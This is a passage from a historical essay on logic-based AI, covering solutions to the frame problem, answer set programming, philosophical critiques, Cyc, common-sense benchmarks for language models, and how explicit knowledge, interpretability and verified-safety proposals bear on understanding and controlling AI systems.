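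McCarthy knew the argument from a Yale report of October 1985 and replied in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a file dated 17 January. He was surprised at "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" given so little evidence. He thought all three logics might handle the example if someone revised the axioms, for instance by treating causes as objects. In his view, a definite negative result would have to identify a general property of the reasoning that logic-based systems lack. That had happened once before, when researchers realised that common sense is non-monotonic and that everything they had regarded as logic was monotonic.

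McCarthy also disputed the report's claim that circumscription needs a unique minimal model. From a circumscription that leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, one can still infer that he is conservative, as Republicans normally are, and that he affirms rather than swears, as Quakers normally do. But McCarthy conceded that this did not answer the main problem. He turned out to be right about revised axioms, but the hope that one could attach "normally" to a rule and leave the rest to a general mechanism did not recover.

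### Explaining every change

Andrew Haas proposed in 1987 to start from the change instead of the action. For each fluent, he listed the actions that could have changed it. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea and named such lists *explanation-closure axioms*. For a robot that carries things, one of them is

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

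If the robot holds x before action a but not after it, then a was either putting x down or dropping it. Suppose the robot walks across the room with a box. Walking is neither putting the box down nor dropping it, so the robot still has the box. This is ordinary first-order reasoning with no minimisation, but it requires the assumption that different action names denote different actions. Otherwise "walk" might be another name for "drop".

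The axiom does not mention walking, so it also covers painting, dialling and every other action that does not affect the robot's grip. Schubert argued that closure axioms are much shorter than frame axioms because few actions change a given fluent, while any one action leaves most fluents unchanged.

In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) addressed the Yale problem with an axiom stating that a gun stops being loaded only if someone fires, unloads or spins it. In his version the victim is a turkey, and a man called Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6 and fires it between times 10 and 12. Because the notation uses clock times, Schubert had to add the assumption that Joe did nothing else. It then follows that the gun stays loaded until Joe fires it and that the turkey dies.

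Schubert assumed that Joe did nothing else, arguing that a storyteller would have mentioned it if Joe had unloaded the gun. If the storyteller adds that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the firing, a listener is no longer sure that the gun is loaded, even though the added sentence is true whatever happened and so gives no information. Adding a tautology could not invalidate a conclusion in any reasonable logic. Part of what people conclude from the story therefore comes from the conventions of storytelling, and it was a mistake to expect it to follow logically from a literal translation of the sentences.

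Closure axioms also avoid some unsupported conclusions that follow from minimising change. Suppose that fragile objects break if the robot drops them, and that the robot drops a cup that may or may not be fragile. Minimising change implies, without evidence for either, that the cup did not break and therefore was not fragile. Schubert's closure axiom, that things break only if the robot drops them, leaves both questions open.

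A common objection is that closure axioms are themselves fragile. An axiom saying that a wall changes colour only if someone paints or papers it may hold in a simple world, but it fails in one where people also spray, tile and panel walls. Schubert replied that axioms about effects have the same weakness, and that hardly anyone apologises for assuming that firing a loaded gun at the victim kills him. This seems a fair reply, but it does not solve the qualification problem. Schubert thought that unexpected obstacles, such as a potato in a car's tailpipe, called for non-monotonic or probabilistic methods.

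### One axiom per fluent

Schubert wrote his closure axioms by hand. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, which he subtitled "a simple solution (sometimes)", showed how to derive them mechanically from the axioms about effects and merge the two. The result is a *successor-state axiom* for each fluent, which gives exactly when the fluent is true after an action. A fluent is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action does not make it false. Writing Alive(s) in place of T(alive, s), the Yale example needs two:

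Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The victim is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the gun was already loaded or the action was to load it.

The death follows from three substitutions. With load for a and s0 for s, the right-hand side of the second axiom is true because load = load, so Loaded(s1) holds. With wait for a and s1 for s, the right-hand side is true again because Loaded(s1) is true, so the gun is loaded in s2. With shoot for a and s2 for s, the right-hand side of the first axiom is false because the action is shooting and the gun is loaded, so ¬Alive(s3) holds. The unloading model no longer satisfies the axioms, since it has the gun loaded in s1 but not in s2.

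The victim's death follows even without the assumption that different action names denote different actions. The assumption is needed to prove that he is alive until the shot, because if "wait" were another name for "shoot", he would die during the wait.

With 20 actions and 50 fluents, 50 successor-state axioms replace the 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms. Each is short because it mentions only the actions that affect its fluent. One declaration can state that all 20 action names denote different actions.

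If someone later introduces an action that unloads the gun, the axiom for Loaded has to change, because as it stands nothing can unload a gun. It becomes

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

The person only has to add that unloading empties the gun, and a program can then derive the new axiom and leave the one for Alive unchanged. This comes close to what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. The reasoning within each set of axioms is monotonic, but the program withdraws the old axiom and everything that depended on it.

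The derivation depends on the assumption that the stated effects are the only effects. Schubert thought this assumption would fail in realistic domains and even in some simple ones. If a robot goes to a table, it ends up next to the table, but it may also end up next to a nearby chair, depending on its exact path. The robot comes to be next to a thing only if it goes to that thing or to something near it. One cannot replace "only if" with "if and only if", so one cannot write a successor-state axiom. Schubert therefore kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate.

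*Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) adds that both Schubert's and Reiter's methods are limited to deterministic actions. According to Brachman and Levesque (2005), the basic situation calculus that Reiter's solution works with also excludes hidden actions by others, simultaneous actions, and continuous actions such as pushing an object from one place to another.

### The frame default and the space shuttle

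Reiter had published another solution eleven years earlier. His 1980 paper on default logic contains the *frame default*: if x has property R in a situation, and it is consistent to assume that x still has R after an action, conclude that it does. Reiter did not try the rule on any domain, and after 1986 the Yale example seemed to count heavily against it. But Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default, as Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Their version in default logic kept the predicate Ab and assumed by default that things were not abnormal, rather than applying a default directly to being alive or loaded.

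Changing the default is not enough if the effect of shooting is still written as an implication, which says that if the gun is loaded in s2, the victim is not alive in s3. An implication can also be used in reverse. A reasoner may assume by default that the victim is still alive in s3 and deduce that the gun was not loaded in s2. This prevents the frame default from keeping the gun loaded and brings back the unloading model. The remedy is to write the effect as a one-way rule, which lets the reasoner infer death from a loaded gun but not an unloaded gun from survival.

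Prolog, a programming language based on logic, already used one-way rules. A condition in a Prolog rule may begin with "not", and it succeeds if Prolog tries and fails to prove what follows. In 1987 several researchers noticed that such rules correspond to Reiter's defaults. So when Reiter published default logic, existing Prolog systems already partly implemented it, but nobody had thought of using them that way.

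Prolog cannot handle every set of defaults. Given the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", it runs until it exhausts its memory. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz gave such programs a precise meaning through *answer sets*. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, one deletes every rule with a condition "not L" where L is in the set, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The set is an answer set if the statements that can be derived from these rules are exactly those in the set. The two rules above have two answer sets, one containing only p and the other only q.

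In this notation, with t counting the steps in a sequence of actions, the frame default becomes

holds(f, t+1) ← holds(f, t), not ¬holds(f, t+1)

Here ¬ means that a statement is false, and "not" means that there is no reason to believe it. A fluent stays true if there is no reason to believe that it has become false, and a matching rule keeps false fluents false. The proposed set for the unloading model includes the statement that the gun is unloaded after the wait. No rule yields that statement, because the gun was loaded before the wait and waiting has no effects, so the set is not an answer set. In the only answer set, the victim dies.

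From 1997 researchers built answer set solvers, programs that find these sets with search methods from software for propositional logic. That year Yannis Dimopoulos, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler used answer sets for planning. Their method leaves the choice of actions open and requires the goal to hold at the end, so each answer set describes a plan that works.

Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues (2001), in *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle*, applied the method to the shuttle's Reaction Control System (RCS), which manoeuvres the craft in space. Their program is known as the RCS Advisor or USA-Advisor, after United Space Alliance, the company that managed the system. According to Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira's *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems*, the RCS has 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves, 33 switches and around 160 computer commands. Astronauts normally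 look up the switch settings for a manoeuvre in a manual, but a stuck switch can make the printed sequence useless, and there are too many combinations of faults to plan for them all. Flight controllers then have to devise a new sequence, and the team built the program to help them check or find one.

Balduccini and Gelfond report in *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems* that the program usually finds a plan in seconds, although there are more than 200 possible actions. For tasks with many faults, the search took hours until the designers supplemented the logic with practical advice, such as not opening a working valve when there is no pressure behind it. Balduccini and Gelfond also note that a proof of the program's correctness does not cover the rules about the shuttle itself, which only experts on the shuttle can check. Work on deploying the program was still under way when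 they wrote.

### Indirect effects and long sequences

By 2001 researchers had largely solved the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes had stated it, provided someone could supply the actions and their effects. Indirect effects were harder. In *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, Lifschitz (2012) gives the example of Bob, who walks into a room with his phone in his hand, so the phone enters the room too. Similarly, a spoon moves with its cup. The *ramification problem* is how to represent such effects without listing them separately for every action.

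Lifschitz explained that the designers of the shuttle program chose the frame default over explanation closure because of the problem of indirect effects. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch. A valve then takes the position of its switch, fuel flows through the open valve, and a jet becomes ready to fire. The program has a rule for each link, and the frame default keeps everything else as it was. A successor-state axiom for the readiness of a jet would have to list every switch and command that could affect it through the valves and circuits in between.

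One-way rules also help with the spoon example. If the spoon is in the cup and the cup is on the tray, a rule can yield that the spoon is on the tray. The rule cannot be run backwards to conclude that the spoon stayed in the cupboard and so must have slipped out of the cup. But people still have to decide which fluents persist. In the shuttle program, Balduccini and colleagues excluded leaks from the frame default. A part of the plumbing counts as leaking only while the rules support that conclusion, so the program doesn't carry an old leak forward after someone closes the valve that feeds it.

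The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, called successor-state axioms an optimal solution, but only for representation. A program that applies each axiom at each step needs 5,000 applications to work out all fifty fluents after a hundred actions, even if each action changes only two fluents, which makes at most 200 changes. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, addressed this *inferential* frame problem with axioms that update the state as a whole, so that facts an action does not affect carry over together.

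STRIPS, an early planning program, had long used a similar shortcut, the "sleeping dog" strategy of leaving a fact in place until an action changes it. Schubert showed in 1990 that suitable closure axioms make this strategy deductively sound, although many researchers had believed that ordinary logic could not justify it.

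## The reception of logic-based AI and the case for explicit knowledge (1987 to 2026)

Drew McDermott, who had been a leading advocate of logic in AI, gave up the approach before these solutions appeared. In 1987 the journal *Computational Intelligence* published his essay "A Critique of Pure Reason" with replies from other researchers. The problem he and Hanks had found the year before was only one of his reasons for abandoning logic.

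McDermott's main target was a plan by Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's 1969 co-author, to write down in logic what everyone knows about the physical world before anyone wrote a program to use it. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, because then one could test axioms on paper by checking whether the right conclusions follow. But he thought most interesting inferences are not deductions. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty, for example, is guessing at a cause. If most reasoning is like this, a system's conclusions depend on its program as well as its axioms, so nobody can judge the axioms until there is a program.

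McCarthy's computer files contain two replies from October 1986, when the essay was already circulating. The unsigned *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) asks instead which inferences people can usefully carry out as deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry sees at a glance that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Euclid's axioms made the same inference a deduction, but such advances take years of foundational work, and doing the same for common sense would too.

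The closure axioms of Haas and Schubert illustrate this on a small scale. If a cup becomes empty only when someone drinks from it or spills it, and a full cup has become empty, we can deduce that one of these happened. But someone must first list the possible causes, which takes most of the effort.

The second reply, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), concedes that explaining the cup takes more than deduction, and that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it. It still challenges the critics to find a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise", and predicts that anyone who tries will end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models now look like the better method, at least for everyday knowledge, and their designers did not build them on logic.

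Some of the published commentators did not side with McCarthy. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox PARC thought McDermott had been too gentle, and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but does not want to believe it. Jon Doyle, who had collaborated with McDermott in 1980, largely agreed with him. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle described reasoning as an activity and argued that most of the deductions open to a reasoner at any moment are a waste of time. Which ones are worth making depends on what the reasoner wants, so two agents with identical beliefs could be "intelligent or stupid". Doyle still wanted to keep one part of the programme, the practice of describing a system's knowledge before programming it, and he thought the description should include the system's preferences and plans.

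### The wider frame problem

Philosophers had meanwhile taken over the name "frame problem" for the difficulty Doyle described. In Daniel Dennett's well-known story, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones, and runs out of time while still working through the irrelevant ones.

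Reiter's axioms would have shortened the second robot's proof about the walls, and the sleeping-dog strategy would have made it unnecessary. But neither gives the robot a way to identify the bomb as what it should think about. A successor-state axiom presupposes a list of fluents, and in the Yale example somebody had already chosen the two that mattered, being alive and being loaded. The philosophers were asking how a mind makes that choice for itself when it could consider anything else. Bar-Hillel had asked much the same question in 1958.

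Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that anything a person knows might turn out to bear on the consequences of an action, just as any fact might bear on a scientific theory. Giving a robot rules about what is relevant is difficult because relevance depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters. So the robot has to recognise which context it is in. Hubert Dreyfus objected that it could do this only by picking out the relevant features of the context, which requires a broader context, and so on without end.

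One reply is that people also overlook consequences, as novice chess players do, so a robot could stop checking for them early. Fodor answered that this leaves open where to stop. Fast retrieval does not solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first think that the two are worth looking up together.

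Fodor also attacked the law of inertia. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most facts unchanged. Logic can express this change in a line or two, so the example does not affect the technical frame problem. It does show that the law holds only for a sensible choice of predicates, which logic does not provide.

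McCarthy could not ignore all this, because he wanted a machine with general common sense. Someone who only wants useful programs can. The designers of the space shuttle program, for example, knew which valves and switches mattered.

Language models also challenge the philosophers' arguments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 versions of language models, current in early 2025, to guide someone to a library. Oka gave them ten facts about the city, including a building close to collapse and mimosa in flower, and asked which ones affected the route. Several of the commercial systems scored well. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single prompt repeated five times, and a list of ten facts removes most of the difficulty that Fodor and Dreyfus had in mind. Everyday use is better evidence, because language models often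 pick out what matters in texts on any subject, though nobody wrote them rules of relevance. Fodor could still reply that a working system does not explain how relevance works.

### Common sense from data

The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in Austin, Texas, in 1984. His staff entered facts and rules in a formal language, and he hoped that the system would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By his death in 2023, it held tens of millions of assertions. Companies and government agencies had used it for particular tasks, but it had never begun to learn on its own as he had planned. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had the fluency and breadth it lacked.

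Cyc departed from McCarthy's approach in two ways that matter for the argument about control. Its designers divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts because they could not keep all of it consistent, and they relied on many specialised reasoning modules because general theorem proving was too slow.

In 2011 Hector Levesque, who had worked on the situation calculus with Reiter, proposed testing machines for common sense with *Winograd schemas*. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small". The machine has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, so grammar doesn't help, and Levesque expected that a machine would need to know something about trophies and suitcases.

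At the first contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, and it needed 90% to go on to the next round. In early 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 reached about 71% on a standard set of 273 questions. Later that year a research team trained another language model, RoBERTa, on some 40,000 similar problems written by paid online workers, and it reached 90%. Neither system contained explicit axioms about everyday objects such as suitcases. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who included organisers of the challenge, accepted that the machines had passed and concluded that the test had been a poorer measure of common sense than its inventors believed.

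People disagree about what common sense contains, which is part of the difficulty. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, had 2,046 people each judge fifty statements from a set of 4,407. The participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most others would. Only 57% agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers put the same questions to 35 language models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, and scored people and models on how well they matched and predicted the majority. Twenty-five models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than about 64% of participants. The models' scores had no clear relation to which ones users preferred in conversation. Because the test rewards agreement with the majority, a model can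 lose points for correctly judging a proverb that most people misjudge. The disagreement is a bigger problem for Cyc's approach than for language models, because whoever writes the axioms has to decide whose common sense to include.

Reasoning about actions is closer to McCarthy's own subject. Wu and Liu's *ProRAC* (2025) tested three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) on questions about what is true after a sequence of up to 19 actions. It compared posing the whole problem at once with a step-by-step method. In the step-by-step method, the model first extracts the initial state. It then receives one action at a time, with a description of that action's conditions and effects, and writes out the new state of every object. It answers the question after the last action. In a domain of crates, hoists and trucks, the step-by-step method raised GPT-4o's score on tracking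 the state from 74% to 95%. In another domain, where the text spells out every connection between locations, it lowered the score from 80% to 53%.

The errors would have been familiar to McCarthy and Hayes. Sometimes an object that had nothing to do with the action changed its state. Sometimes the language model missed an indirect effect, such as when it lifted one block off another but did not record that the lower block was now clear. And sometimes it added a condition that did not exist and so classed a possible action as impossible. The logicists had worked to avoid restating everything that an action leaves unchanged, but in ProRAC the language model copies all of it out at every step, and each copy is another chance for error. These scores describe the systems of 2024, not those of late 2026, but they do show that a learned system can make the old mistakes without containing any frame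 axioms.

### Understanding and control

If common sense can be learned from data, the remaining argument for writing it down concerns what people can do with the result. McCarthy and Hayes raised this in 1969 when they discussed evolving programs by simulated natural selection, warning that a program "intelligent in a way its designer did not understand might get out of control". Training a neural network is different from mutating programs, but it raises the same concern because engineers choose the training procedure and not the knowledge it produces. McCarthy and Hayes were wrong, however, to expect that trying to understand intelligence would succeed sooner than evolving it.

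McCarthy (2003) later made the wish for control more exact in *Elaboration Tolerance*. He used the term for the ability to accept changes to a representation without having to start all over, and tested it on about twenty variations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In one, there are four of each, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. In another, there is one oar on each bank, so only one person can cross at first. In a third, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk beside the boat. A person can understand each change from a single added sentence, and McCarthy wanted a logical system to do the same.

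His own axioms failed the test. One of them allows a group to cross only if it has one or two members. To let Jesus walk across, McCarthy had to edit this axiom to exclude him from the count, which requires knowing exactly how the axiom is written. He called this "education by brain surgery". Even changing the number of missionaries from three to four required this kind of edit. He admitted that he did not know how to write a formalisation that would tolerate most of the variations.

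This admission is uncomfortable because the Advice Taker was supposed to learn from being told things. A present-day language model accepts all of these variations in plain English, but there is no guarantee that the new sentence will have the right effect and no other. With logical axioms, one can list the sentences a conclusion depends on, withdraw one, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

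Some proposals for controlling advanced AI are attempts to recover that kind of guarantee without writing the whole system in logic. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call for three components: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the description is right. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on these lines led by Dalrymple.

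The first component requires an account of what follows from each action, which the situation calculus was meant to provide, so it inherits the qualification problem. A proof that a robot will not injure anyone covers only the ways of causing injury included in the description. Such a description may be nearly complete for a chip or a piece of software, but nobody knows how to write a nearly complete one for a hospital or a city.

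McCarthy himself showed that a system with readable rules can still go badly wrong. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred explicit rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections, and it could display the rules behind its advice. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy pointed out that if MYCIN were told a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no concept of a patient, a doctor, or events that happen one after another. A doctor who read its rules might find nothing false in them, because the problem was missing knowledge.

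Readable names can hide such gaps. Nils Nilsson, who defended the logicist position in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987), accepted that a formula like ∀x(Box(x) → Green(x)) in a machine's memory does not by itself show that the machine believes all boxes are green. Replacing *Box* and *Green* with P17 and P18 throughout leaves every proof valid. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* treats the English words as mnemonics, harmless as long as nobody relies on connotations that are missing from the axioms. People constantly rely on such connotations. Everyone who read the Yale shooting axioms knew that guns do not unload themselves, but the axioms allowed it, which surprised even specialists.

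Nilsson held that symbols get their meaning from the models of the axioms. Birnbaum (1991) objected in *Rigor mortis* that this fails if the axioms contain a contradiction, because they then have no model and, in ordinary logic, every sentence follows from them. One mistake would therefore make a whole knowledge base meaningless, yet a person's beliefs don't lose their meaning when a few of them conflict. Birnbaum preferred to say that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in the system's reasoning, perception and action. On that view, nobody can find out what a system knows just by reading its sentences.

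Each rule may be easy to read, but a large number of them makes the behaviour of the whole system harder to understand. Ten thousand rules form nearly fifty million pairs, and a contradiction may arise only when three or more rules are combined. Cyc's separate contexts keep a contradiction from spreading, but an auditor then has to work out which contexts apply to a question.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this comparison in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, in response to the common complaint that neural networks are hopelessly opaque. 1a3orn argued that any system with comparable abilities would be very complicated. A neural network builds its complexity by repeating a few simple operations many times, so a technique for studying one part has a good chance of working on others. In a vast collection of hand-written rules and special-purpose modules,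 a technique that works on one part might not work on others.

Researchers have made some use of that foothold. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), extracted millions of patterns of activity from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which corresponded to recognisable concepts. One was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's replies mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even identified the model as the bridge. Such experiments test a pattern's label by checking whether changing the pattern has the effects the label predicts. Birnbaum asked for this sort of evidence, which a name in an axiom does not supply. Much of a network remains unexplained, and researchers who find a concept in it are far from knowing everything the network will do with that concept.

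### Letting a learned system propose and logic check

Hybrid systems are meant to keep the traceable reasoning of explicit knowledge without requiring people to write everything by hand. They have worked best in mathematics, where a language model writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks every step, much as the Missouri program was meant to do. If a step fails, the model tries again. Nobody needs to understand how the model found a step, because the checker rejects invalid ones. In 2026 AI systems produced long computer-checked proofs of major theorems in this way. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

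Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, instead build logic into the network itself. They translate formulas of propositional logic into a type of neural network that assigns a number, called an energy, to each combination of true and false statements. The combinations that satisfy the formulas get the lowest energy, so the network reasons by searching for low energy. It can also learn from data, and in their tests it did so better than the systems they compared it with on five of seven data sets. They argue that such networks would let users question and intervene in an AI system. They also argue that the networks would allow guarantees of correctness or fairness, but these too would cover only what the formulas state.

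Outside mathematics, those formulas are missing. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's reading exercise. The exercise says that the arctic fox is brown in summer and that its coat turns white in winter, then asks whether it turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A logic solver returns "unknown" because the text does not mention that white surfaces reflect light. Nobody writing for children would think to include that fact, and it is hard to predict which facts a solver will need until it has failed.

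Their system, ARGOS, gets the missing facts from a language model. It gives the model one or two statements that the solver has already derived, and the model completes a rule that begins with them, such as "if the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun". The model then scores the rule from 0 to 1 for common sense and again for relevance. If both scores exceed 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and runs the solver again. In the researchers' illustration, three added rules are enough to refute the claim about the fox. In each round, ARGOS also has the model answer the question five times and accepts the majority answer if the majority is large enough. The required majority shrinks in later rounds, so some answers rest on a vote rather than a proof. In tests with language models from 2023 and 2024, ARGOS did considerably better than earlier methods on problems from which the researchers had removed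 common-sense information.

ARGOS partly addresses the philosophers' problem, since a learned system now suggests what is relevant. But the logic no longer checks the part most likely to be wrong, which is the axioms the language model supplies. In mathematics, people agree on the axioms in advance, and the language model supplies only the steps from them to the theorem. ARGOS counts a rule as common sense if the language model rates it as true without any context. The solver can reject a rule that contradicts the text, but it cannot check whether a rule is true of the world, such as whether white fur reflects sunlight.

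The problem of exceptions also returns, because ARGOS adds its rules as ordinary implications, with no abnormality predicate to limit them. If a story mentions a penguin and the language model generates the rule that the penguin flies if it is a bird, the solver will derive the false conclusion that it flies, even though each step of the proof is valid.
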